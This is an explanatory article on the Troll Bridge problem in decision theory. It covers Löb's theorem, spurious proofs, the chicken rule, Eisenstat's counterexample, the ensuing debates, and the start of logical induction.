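# The Troll Bridge problem and decision theories that decorrelate actions from their predictors

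## Background: choosing by conditional reasoning, and Löb's theorem

Troll Bridge is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what makes one choice better than another. An agent would gain something by crossing a bridge. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, but not otherwise. An agent that reasons logically about its own workings can prove that crossing ends in an explosion, so it never crosses. Oddly, the proof succeeds only because the agent would act on it.

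The Troll Bridge problem comes out of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and on web forums close to it, where mathematicians and programmers have tried to define exactly what it means for a program to choose well. One way around the problem that they have discussed is decorrelation, in which the agent arranges its choice so that, by its own probabilities, the choice is independent of everything that might predict it. Understanding the reasons for this approach requires some older material, starting with what a program can know about itself.

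### Agents that are part of the world

Textbook decision theory treats the agent as outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who looks for the button presses that produce the best pictures on the screen and never has to think about themselves. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it also has to reason correctly about its own code and beliefs.

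Suppose a program must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and that it will in fact output 10. That output follows mathematically from its code, so "the program outputs 5" is a false mathematical statement, which anyone with the code and enough time can refute, including the program itself. But to choose sensibly, the program needs a counterfactual for each note, an estimate of what would happen if it took that note, and the counterfactual for the $5 note starts from an impossibility.

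Philosophers call a counterfactual of this kind a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, note that some counterpossibles seem meaningful. For example, we can explain how internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP (if every problem with quickly checkable answers were also quickly solvable), and the explanation would still make sense after a proof that P and NP differ. But formal logic gives us no way to tell good counterpossible claims from bad ones, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

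People take the $10 without trouble. In a reply to a reader of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), Demski suggested that people may well hold absurd views about the option they reject, for instance that they would have to be blind to pick up the $5. Such views are harmless because people still end up with the $10. The worry is an agent that takes the $5, knows that it does, and holds an equally absurd view of the $10 that nothing ever corrects.

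### Two ways to score an action

Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores an action by its conditional expectation, which is the utility the agent should expect after adding "I take this action" to its beliefs. Causal decision theory (CDT) scores an action by what the action causes. In the best-known formal version, the agent draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts every arrow leading into its own action, sets the action, and works out which effects change. Writers on Troll Bridge often use "CDT" more broadly, for any theory whose counterfactuals may differ from conditional expectations.

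EDT and CDT disagree in Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take two boxes or only the second. The first box contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. An EDT agent takes only the second box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there, and almost always gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both, because the predictor has already acted and the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the second alone, whatever the second contains. It usually gets $1,000.

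The smoking lesion problem, by contrast, favors CDT. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a brain lesion causes both cancer and a fondness for cigarettes. Smoking is therefore evidence of the lesion, so a simple EDT agent abstains, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer. A CDT agent smokes. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who knows how much it wants to smoke already has this evidence, and that smoking adds no more.

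In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) designed a case to avoid that defence. An investing agent sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real, then writes to demand $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Once the agent has the letter, paying implies no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing implies a scandal and a loss of $150 million, so EDT pays. But an agent that pays gets the letter 99.6% of the time and loses about $100 million on average, whereas one that refuses loses $0.6 million on average.

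EDT also has trouble when an agent knows what it will do. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). If A is taking the $5 and the agent is certain that it won't, this is 0/0. A little doubt about the hardware makes the fraction well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, the agent is a damaged machine that would pay a good deal to have someone reset it, so the best action can look like a bad one.

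Proof-based decision theory uses proofs instead of probabilities. The agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take action a, I get utility u", and takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility. Its logic is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express facts about both, including the agent itself.

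In these sentences, "if" has its logical sense, so "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. Once PA refutes "I take the 10", it therefore proves "if I take the 10, I get u" for every u. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a program has the options Low, Medium and High but always outputs Low. An analyst using this method to advise the program may report Medium as the best choice available, only because PA can prove that the program never outputs Medium.

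### Löb's theorem

The notation □X means "PA proves X", which PA can express using the encoding. Anyone who trusts PA believes □X → X, "if PA proves X, then X", for every X. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that PA can prove □X → X only if it can also prove X.

Löb's theorem bears on choice because it concerns self-reference. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces an introduction to the theorem by Patrick LaVictoire, explains that the theorem captures the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

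The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduce the proof with a mock demonstration that there is a Santa Claus. It uses a sentence S that reads "if S is true, there is a Santa Claus". If S is true, then what it states holds, and so does its if-part, so there is a Santa Claus. This reasoning shows that if S is true, there is a Santa Claus, which is S itself. So S is true, and there is a Santa Claus. PA avoids the paradox because it cannot express "true". But it can express "provable", and with that word instead, the argument becomes a sound proof.

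The real proof needs a few facts about □. If PA proves X, then PA proves □X, because PA can check a finished proof. If PA proves both "X → Y" and X, then it proves Y. PA also proves both of these facts about itself, and the first becomes □X → □□X.

Now assume that PA proves □X → X. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "□S → X".

1. Suppose □S. Then PA proves S, and so it proves "□S → X", which is what S amounts to.
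2. On the same supposition PA also proves □S.
3. From these two PA can prove X. Hence □S → □X.
4. By assumption □X → X. Hence □S → X.
5. But "□S → X" is equivalent to S. So PA has proved S, with no supposition left over.
6. Since PA proves S, it proves □S, and line 4 then gives X.

Let X be a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ then means that PA is consistent, i.e. that it does not prove a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved that sentence, it would prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

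The result gives no reason to doubt PA. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a proof in PA that PA is consistent would not be reassuring. An agent that reasons in PA can never rule out □⊥, so it must always consider the case in which PA proves a contradiction, and therefore every other sentence. People reasoning outside PA are confident that this case is not real, but the agent cannot prove that it isn't.

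### The 5-and-10 problem

The choice between the two notes from earlier is a complete decision problem. A is the agent's output and U is the amount it gets. If A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 10. Demski and Garrabrant give the agent the source code of the world and of itself. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

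Surprisingly, such a proof exists. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". We can carry out the following argument in PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then the agent, searching long enough, finds a proof in which the 5 comes out ahead (this one, or another like it that comes sooner). So A = 5.
3. The world pays what the agent takes, so U = 5. The first half of P is true.
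4. Since A = 5, the statement "A = 10" is false. So "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true, as any such sentence with a false if-part is. The second half of P is true.
5. Lines 1 to 4 show that if PA proves P, then P. In symbols, □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

This reasoning contains no logical mistake, and P is even true, given what the agent does. Such a proof is called spurious, meaning that it shows an action is bad but holds only because the agent, on finding it, doesn't take the action. More thinking time makes the problem worse, because the agent finds the proof only if it searches long enough.

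The procedure favours the $5 in one respect, because it takes the $10 only if it fails to find a proof. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge this and consider a fairer agent, which searches for any proofs about what its actions yield, starting with the shortest, and takes the better action. That agent takes the $10, because the non-spurious proofs here are very short.

Honest proofs need not stay short. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger and imagines a world that runs a long and complicated computation before it pays out the 10. The honest proof has to work through the computation. The spurious proof concerns a branch that the agent never enters, so it can skip the computation and may well be shorter. If that branch paid 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice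 by luck, and an observer who saw only the choice could not tell that the proof was spurious.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, derived the same result for an agent that finds a separate proof for each action and compares them. His derivation supposes that PA proves "A = 5" and concludes, again through Löb, that the agent takes the 5. At two steps it passes from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find that proof". The second step requires the agent to know something about its own search order, namely that it would find a proof of "if A = 10 then U = 0" before any proof that gives the 10 a different value. Without some such knowledge the argument must fail, since otherwise the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the 10, and PA would contradict itself.

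### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair in 2011, which he summed up as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, wrote it up as an agent. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the family of theories for which people first devised these proof-searching agents.) The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether PA proves a given sentence. It works in this order:

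1. If PA proves, for some action a, that the agent does not take a, take a.
2. Otherwise find, for each action, a utility u such that PA proves "if I take this action, I get u".
3. Take the action with the highest u.

The first step is the chicken rule, also known as playing chicken with the universe. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent never acts on this rule, because a proof that the agent does not take a would make the agent take a, and PA would have proved a falsehood.

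The chicken rule blocks the spurious argument in the 5-and-10 problem when the agent checks the 10 first. Suppose that PA proves P, and therefore "if A = 10 then U = 0". From the code of the world, PA also proves "if A = 10 then U = 10". Both can hold only if A is not 10, so PA proves that the agent does not take the 10. The chicken rule then makes the agent take it. The argument fails at line 2, which needed A = 5. □P now implies that A = 10 and U = 10, which makes P false, so the argument no longer establishes the □P → P that Löb's theorem requires. If PA is consistent, it does not prove P. The remaining proofs correctly show that taking the $5 gives U = 5 and taking the $10 gives U = 10, so the agent takes the $10.

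Slepnev's example was Newcomb's problem, written as a program in which the predictor runs the agent's code. "If I take one box, I get 1,000,000" and "if I take both, I get 1,000" then follow from the world program without any analysis of the agent. By the argument just given, PA proves no other values for these actions, so the agent takes one box. This is the same choice EDT makes, because the agent's choice and the prediction are the output of one algorithm and PA treats them that way.

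For one class of agents, there is no alternative to the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen studied agents that hold a list of possible utilities for each action and test them in order until PA proves one. If PA refutes an action, every utility on its list becomes provable, and the agent records the first. If that utility is low, the agent may reject the action for no good reason. He proved that only one way of ordering the lists guarantees the best result in every problem of this type, which is to put the highest conceivable utility first for every action. An agent with such lists favors any action that PA refutes, which amounts to following the chicken rule. The proof-based algorithm that Soares and Fallenstein describe has the same feature, because it tries outcomes from best to worst.

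Benson-Tilsen was still unhappy with the rule. The agent seems to undermine its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to probabilities. In one framework he considered, "take any action that has probability zero" may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

The post *two issues with playing chicken with the universe* raises a different objection, that the rule blocks proofs about the action but not proofs about things correlated with the action. Suppose that a perfect predictor will announce "5", and that the agent can prove this from the predictor's workings without first proving anything about its own choice. The agent can also prove that if it takes the 10, the predictor announces "10". Taking the 10 then implies a contradiction, so the agent can again prove the spurious counterfactual.

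This complaint fails against Slepnev's agent. Given the two proofs, PA can prove in one more step that the agent does not take the 10. The oracle reports this, which triggers the rule. The complaint does hold for agents whose proof search has gaps, as any real program's must. Garrabrant argued similarly in the discussion of *Decision Theory* that such an agent might never prove "I take the 5", and so never trigger the rule, yet prove "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" and complete the Löbian loop through that.

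The chicken rule's most important drawback for Troll Bridge remains even with a perfect oracle. Without the rule, the agent takes an action because it has proved that the action leads to the best outcome. With the rule, it may instead take an action because PA proved that it would not. In the 5-and-10 problem, with the 10 checked first, PA can prove exactly when this second reason applies. If PA proves that the agent does not take the 10, PA also proves that the rule fires and the agent takes it, which is a contradiction. Conversely, if PA proves a contradiction, it proves everything, including that the agent does not take the 10, so the rule fires. "I take the 10 because of the chicken rule" is therefore equivalent to □⊥, which the agent can never rule out.

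This does no harm when the agent chooses between two banknotes, because a $10 note is worth $10 regardless of why the agent takes it. But the chicken rule causes a new failure when the payoff depends on the reason for the action, as it does when the troll reacts to why the agent crosses the bridge.

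## The first version, mid-2010s: an agent that acts on proofs

The problem began as a counterexample to a conjecture about counterfactuals, and the troll and bridge were added later. At a MIRI workshop on decision theory in the mid-2010s, Scott Garrabrant proposed using the length of proofs to tell good counterpossible claims from bad ones. He conjectured that a sentence ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of a sentence φ, meaning that ψ would hold if φ did, when the shortest proof of "if φ then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ then not ψ". Counterfactuals that pass this test are called proof-length counterfactuals.

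### Judging counterfactuals by the length of proofs

The program that chooses between two banknotes shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose that it will output 10. Since "the program outputs 5" is false, PA proves both the sensible claim "if it outputs 5, it gets $5" and the silly claim "if it outputs 5, it gets $0". The sensible claim follows directly from the payoff in the world's code. Proving the silly one requires first proving that the program does not output 5, which may take many steps. In that case, the sensible claim has the shorter proof.

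Garrabrant deliberately kept the conjecture informal. Nobody had defined a legitimate counterfactual consequence, and he thought that a definition would solve many open problems in decision theory. He relied on examples instead. In Newcomb's problem, "the second box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", even for an agent that takes only one. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false, but they failed to refute it so many times that they named it the Trolljecture.

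Proof-length counterfactuals generalise the chicken rule. If PA is sound, it never proves that an agent following the rule won't take an action a. So it can't prove both "if I take a, then ψ" and "if I take a, then not ψ", because together they would imply that the agent doesn't take a. If we count a missing proof as infinitely long, every consequence that PA can derive from an action passes Garrabrant's test. The test only requires the competing proofs to be long, and for an agent with the chicken rule they don't exist, so this agent already relies on a special case of proof-length counterfactuals.

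### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat, a researcher in the same circle, refuted the conjecture. His post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two actions. Action 1 gives a utility of 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Action 2 gives a utility of 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if A = 1 then U = 10", and otherwise takes action 2.

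PA proves "if A = 1 then U = 0", even though PA is consistent and we would therefore expect action 1 to give U = 10. To show this, Eisenstat reasons in PA and supposes the opposite, that A = 1 and U is not 0.

1. Since A = 1 and U is not 0, the code of the world implies that PA is consistent.
2. Since A = 1, the agent's search succeeded. So PA proves "if A = 1 then U = 10".
3. PA can check that proof and read the agent's code, so PA also proves that A = 1.
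4. A consistent theory that proves A = 1 and U = 10 does not prove "if A = 1 then U = 0". So we can add "A = 1 and U is not 0" to PA without contradiction.
5. We have now used PA and the supposition to prove that PA plus the supposition is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency. So PA refutes the supposition, which means that it proves "if A = 1 then U = 0".

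The competing claim, "if A = 1 then U is not 0", has no proof. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed, and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. A proof that action 1 never yields 0 would therefore prove that PA is consistent.

Garrabrant's test therefore implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get nothing and PA would be inconsistent. Eisenstat thought both claims were plainly wrong. He allowed that a cautious person might give some probability to each payoff, 0 and 10, but it is strange for a theory of counterfactuals to be certain of the less plausible one.

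The conjecture is about two proofs, and the previous case has only one of them. Eisenstat also gave a version that has both, in which the agent searches only for proofs up to some length n. The wrong claim still has a short proof, whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. "If A = 1 then U = 10" now has a proof as well, because a step-by-step trace of the agent's computation proves in PA that it takes action 2, and anything then follows from A = 1. But this proof must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

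Eisenstat traced the error to line 2, which reasons backward from an effect, the action, to its cause, the search that produced it. The inference is logically valid, but it isn't the kind of reasoning we mean when we ask what would happen if the agent took action 1. Causal decision theory blocks such inferences by cutting the arrows that lead into the action in the causal graph. Eisenstat pointed out that nobody knew how to do the same for logical implications.

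Benja Fallenstein gave a similar example with an agent that uses the chicken rule and checks action 1 first. Action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case action 1 yields 0. PA proves that taking action 1 yields 0, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. The penalty here applies directly to actions that the chicken rule forces.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a revised conjecture that added "PA is consistent" to the axioms before comparing proofs. In Eisenstat's example, these axioms and A = 1 give a very short proof that U = 10, since the world's code specifies that payoff. The proof that U = 0 has to go through Gödel's theorem and is longer, so the revised test gives the sensible answer. The proposal covered only an outside observer judging what an agent would have got, not an agent using the test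 to choose. This version also failed, and an update to the post credits Eisenstat with another counterexample.

The idea of measuring counterfactuals by proof length outlasted both conjectures. *Counterfactual Induction* later used it in a system that assigns something like probabilities to sentences in impossible worlds.

### The troll, the payoffs and the code

In 2019, Demski retold the problem in a post called *Troll Bridge*. He credited all the results to Eisenstat and, with some doubt, the story to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. The problem had been circulating for some time, but only as abstract mathematics, which people found hard to follow and search for.

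The agent wants to get to the other side of a river. It can cross the bridge or take a worse route through the water, which counts as not crossing. Crossing safely is worth +10, being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA proves a contradiction (□⊥).

The agent looks for proofs in this order and acts on the first success:

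1. If PA proves "if I cross, U = 10", cross.
2. If PA proves "if I don't cross, U = 10", don't cross.
3. If PA proves "if I cross, U = 0", cross.
4. If PA proves "if I don't cross, U = 0", don't cross.
5. Otherwise, don't cross.

The agent looks for good outcomes before bad ones, and this order blocks the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem, as a chicken rule would. The order also explains why □⊥ counts as a bad reason to cross. If PA is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including the one in search 1, so the agent would cross because of a worthless proof.

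As PA is in fact consistent, this troll never blows up anything. An agent that just walked across would get its 10.

### The proof

Let L be the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10". The following argument takes place in PA.

1. Suppose □L, that PA proves L.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By its code, the agent crosses only if search 1 or search 3 succeeds. So PA proves either "if the agent crosses, U = 10" or "if the agent crosses, U = 0".
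4. By line 1, PA also proves "if the agent crosses, U = −10". U cannot have two values, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. A sentence with a false if-part is true. So PA proves "if the agent crosses, U = 10".
6. PA can check that it has proved this, and it can read in the agent's code that such a proof makes the agent cross. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
7. By lines 4 and 6, PA proves a contradiction. This is □⊥.
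8. The agent crosses and □⊥, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.
9. Lines 2 to 8 show that if the agent crosses, U = −10. That is L.
10. Lines 1 to 9 show that □L → L, with no supposition left over.
11. By Löb's theorem, PA proves L.

So the agent can prove that crossing ends in an explosion. It can also prove from the world's code that not crossing yields 0. If PA is sound, the first three searches fail and the fourth succeeds, so the agent doesn't cross.

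Demski's presentation goes straight from line 4 to line 7. A reader of the post asked why a proof that the agent doesn't cross should make PA inconsistent, and then supplied lines 5 and 6. Another reader argued instead that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that this agent doesn't cross, because the agent would respond to the proof by crossing. Line 4 contradicts this, so PA is inconsistent.

The order of the suppositions matters too. Demski supposed first that the agent crosses, then □L, and applied Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. Stuart Armstrong objected that Löb's theorem does not allow this. We cannot in general conclude X → Y from X → (□Y → Y). If X is the sentence □Y → Y, the premise is trivially true, and the conclusion would be (□Y → Y) → Y for any Y. With ⊥ for Y, PA would then prove its own inconsistency.

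The proof above avoids the difficulty by supposing □L first. The supposition that the agent crosses ends at line 9, where it becomes the if-part of L, so line 10 is an ordinary theorem of PA and Löb's theorem applies to it. Armstrong noted that the inference is valid if □ refers to proofs that may use X as an extra axiom. Demski's order is also valid on this reading, because a proof of "U = −10" from PA plus "the agent crosses" amounts to a proof of L in PA.

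PA can prove things about the agent's code without running into the halting problem, which one reader had wondered about. The halting problem only rules out a single method that works for every program, so proofs about particular programs are still possible. Here line 2 supposes the output, so the proof only has to consider the ways the code could produce it.

### An excusable choice and a strange belief

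Demski did not blame the agent for staying off the bridge. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove its own consistency, and this agent acts only on what PA can prove. The proof of L makes no difference to the choice. Even without that proof, search 1 would fail, because a proof that crossing yields 10 would lead PA to prove its own consistency. An agent with no view about crossing would still have moved on to search 4 and stayed off the bridge.

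He objects to what the agent believes. The agent is certain that crossing the bridge would cause an explosion, but it ought to be unsure, since it is unsure whether PA is consistent. It also reasons as though it could make PA inconsistent by crossing.

Demski compares this with EDT's refusal to smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | A lesion in the brain | An inconsistency in PA |
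| What the fault makes the agent do | Smoke | Cross |
| Harm that comes with the fault | Cancer | An explosion |
| Why the agent holds back | Smoking is evidence of the lesion | Crossing implies the inconsistency |

The comparison suggests that proof-based decision theory is a form of EDT. In both theories, the agent adds the action to what it knows and works out what follows, as if it had observed itself acting. It doesn't check whether the action causes what follows.

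Demski has come to regard Troll Bridge as the real smoking lesion problem, because he was never satisfied with the original. The usual defence of EDT in the original appeals to the agent's urge to smoke. The agent at the bridge has no such urge to observe, and by Gödel's theorem it cannot confirm that PA is consistent. Demski has often defended EDT against criticisms of this kind, but he concedes that his defences do not work here.

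### Does the result depend on the agent's code?

Armstrong suspected that the result was an artifact of the default action in the agent's last line. If the default were to cross, he argued, the agent could cross without having proved anything, so its crossing would no longer imply that its proof search had succeeded.

Changing the default has no effect on the agent above. PA proves that not crossing pays 0, so search 4 always succeeds and the agent never reaches line 5. The objection is stronger against Eisenstat's agent, which falls back on its default as soon as one search fails. If its default were action 1, it would take action 1 in every case and collect the 10.

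Demski objected that if an agent of that kind reasons sensibly only with the right default, its designer must know the right default in advance, and he doubted there was a way to know it. He also argued that because the troll represents a penalty on crossing for bad reasons, and crossing by default is a bad reason, we can have the troll blow up the bridge in that case too. The agent is then certain of an explosion again. Demski admitted that with this troll he could no longer accuse the agent of trying to control PA's consistency, but he could still object that it uses circular reasoning to reject an action as a sign of its own insanity.

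Armstrong then proposed a more general agent that tries every possible utility from highest to lowest, including −10, and looks for an action that provably yields it. Demski replied that the proof still works. Since not crossing provably yields 0, this agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing yields at least 0. From that proof and □L, PA can prove that the agent doesn't cross, so if the agent does cross, PA is inconsistent as before. Demski thought the proof worked whichever action the agent tried first at each utility, and Armstrong agreed.

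But the order does matter. Suppose the agent tries "don't cross" first. If PA were inconsistent, the first search would succeed, and the agent would stay off the bridge. So if this agent crosses, PA is consistent and the bridge is safe. PA can prove this in a few lines, without Löb's theorem. The agent therefore finds a proof that crossing yields 10, crosses, and gets 10.

This escapes only one troll. The agent would still take one action for a bad reason, but that action is now staying off the bridge. If we swap the payoffs, so that staying gives 10 when PA is consistent and −10 when it isn't, and crossing gives 0, the original proof applies with the two actions exchanged. Armstrong was right that the outcome against a given troll depends on details of the code. But for any fixed search order of this kind, we can construct a troll that beats the agent.

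### Is the reasoning sane after all?

A commenter called Gurkenglas thought the agent's reasoning looked perfectly sensible in plain words. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved that it is consistent. But only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up, and the agent had better not cross.

This argument also gives a second proof of L. Suppose the agent crosses because search 1 succeeded. Then PA proves that crossing yields 10, and from the agent's code it also proves that the agent crosses. So PA proves that the troll does nothing, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent. If search 3 succeeded instead, PA has proved that crossing yields 0. Crossing never yields 0 in this problem, so PA has also proved that the agent doesn't cross,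 and lines 5 to 7 of the first proof again lead to □⊥. This proof never assumes □L, so it is harder to object that the agent believes in the explosion only because it believes in it. Some circularity remains hidden, because Gödel's theorem is a special case of Löb's.

Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that she can expose her queen and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players expose their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves. She concludes that she should expect to bungle the mate if she makes the move, so she doesn't make it. Demski argued that she has to work out what the move leads to before she can call it a poor player's move. Otherwise she may reject a winning move through circular reasoning, since the move looks foolish only because she rejects it.

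Gurkenglas did not accept the example. He argued that a rule of thumb against exposing queens has some value if the player merely has evidence that the move wins, and that if she could prove such sacrifices fail, she would be right to avoid them. He asked for a game like chess in which an agent that requires proof does worse by reasoning this way. Demski could only suggest a game with a troll, an opponent who knows the player well and defeats her plan if she chose it for a foolish reason.

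Gurkenglas also described cases in which a move does give evidence about the player. A player whose skill varies from day to day should treat a few bad moves as a sign that they may play badly for the rest of the game, and can plan for this before the game starts. In another case, several subroutines vote on each move. One of them votes for moving big pieces whatever the position, and the weight of its vote is unknown. If a move it votes for wins, that subroutine may well have enough weight to spoil later moves, and a plan that needs four careful moves should allow for that.

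Demski conceded much of this. He agreed that an agent may expect itself to make foolish moves after making one that looks foolish, and that the reasoning at the bridge makes sense if it is of this kind. He still rejected the purely circular case, where an agent has no independent reason to think an action foolish. But he said he could imagine classing the proof-based agent as sane. That agent does have an independent reason, because an agent that acts only on proofs would never take a risk it couldn't justify with a proof unless something had gone wrong with its logic.

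In this version of the problem, Gurkenglas is right that L is a true statement about the agent and that the agent has good grounds for it. Whether the agent should use L as its estimate of what would happen if it crossed is a separate question.

### Can an agent control whether PA is consistent?

Some supporters of proof-based decision theory accept the conclusion that Demski finds absurd. They think it makes sense for the agent to treat PA's consistency as depending on its action. Demski thinks that whether the problem counts against the theory depends almost entirely on whether this view is reasonable.

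One commenter defended the view with the example of a rolling ball. If someone who reasons in PA sees the ball both stop and keep rolling, then PA is inconsistent. We dismiss this case as impossible because it involves a contradiction, but an agent that reasons in PA cannot rule out that PA is contradictory. In that sense, everything controls the consistency of PA, including the ball and the agent.

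Demski answered that this confuses two statements that PA treats differently. PA proves that a sentence and its negation are never both true, so an agent using PA is sure that the ball won't both stop and roll on. But PA cannot prove the coded statement that none of its own proofs ends in a contradiction. The agent is therefore sure that the world is consistent and unsure only about PA. The commenter accepted the distinction and agreed that the troll's rule uses the statement about proofs. This makes the example much weaker, because the ball would have to do something that the agent already knows it can't do.

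Eisenstat had considered a milder defence when he first presented his example. We know that PA is consistent, but the agent doesn't, and perhaps counterfactuals should depend on what the reasoner knows. "PA would be inconsistent" could then be the right counterfactual for the agent, though not for us. Eisenstat was not convinced. He argued that ignorance should leave the agent with no opinion about what would happen, so it doesn't explain how the agent becomes certain of something we know is wrong.

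Another commenter distinguished the agent's reasoning from an observer's. An observer who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent, while deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause. PA's consistency determines the agent's action, not the reverse. Demski agreed, and Eisenstat similarly diagnosed the backward inference in his own proof.

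Gurkenglas suggested building the distinction into the logic by marking which statements cause which. The agent could then use a proof about utility only if no step in the proof goes from an effect to its cause. He also worried that this ban would forbid good reasoning. Suppose a bridge is safe exactly when PA proves that it is safe. It seems fine for the agent to reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe. The agent doesn't need that backward step here, because the bridge's safety follows from Löb's theorem without any mention of the agent. But nobody in the discussion worked out how to mark causes, the missing piece that Eisenstat had identified.

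Demski objected to the results of letting an agent influence PA's consistency by doing what PA proves it won't do, though not to the idea in principle. Such an agent is certain of an explosion partly because of that same certainty, and it gets less than it could have.

He saw a dilemma for anyone who wants to repair the agent. Without the chicken rule, or a search order that does the same job, the agent acts on the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem. With the rule, there is an action it would take for a bad reason, which a troll can punish. Dropping the rule would do more harm than good, because ordinary spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. Sauer suggested in a comment on the post that an agent confident but not certain of its own consistency could cross because the expected payoff is positive. But Demski's probabilistic version of the problem defeats this too, at least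 for agents that are certain of whatever PA proves.

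## 2016–2017: Decision theories built on logical induction

The agents so far act only on what PA can prove, so they can't treat the consistency of PA as very likely but unproved. To do that, an agent needs probabilities for mathematical sentences. Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply them, because the dominant theories of rational choice assume logical omniscience, which means that an agent can carry out every computation relevant to its decision (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*).

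In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate a problem with standard probability theory using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, since anything implies a truth. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%, which these laws don't allow.

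### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on day n is the sentence's probability on that day. A theorem prover works slowly through the consequences of PA. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The aim is to price sentences accurately long before their proofs arrive.

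A trader is a program that reads the prices each day and places orders to buy and sell. Its running time must grow no faster than some polynomial in n, though the exact limit is not crucial, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. A trader can buy less and less as a price rises towards 50 cents, but it can't jump from buying at 49.99 cents to selling at 50.

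A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains don't, across all assignments of truth values that the published theorems still allow. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day makes 50 cents a day once the proof is published. A trader can also exploit the market without holding any provable sentence. If PA proves "X or Y" but neither X nor Y, a trader can buy ten shares of X at 20 cents and ten of Y at 30 cents, which pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10.

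A logical inductor is a market that no fast trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can run one. Their construction starts with a single trader whose orders change continuously with price, so there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once. The program searches for prices close enough to that point that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so less than a dollar over all time. The program then combines all fast traders, each with a budget, into one giant trader and sets prices against it in the same way.

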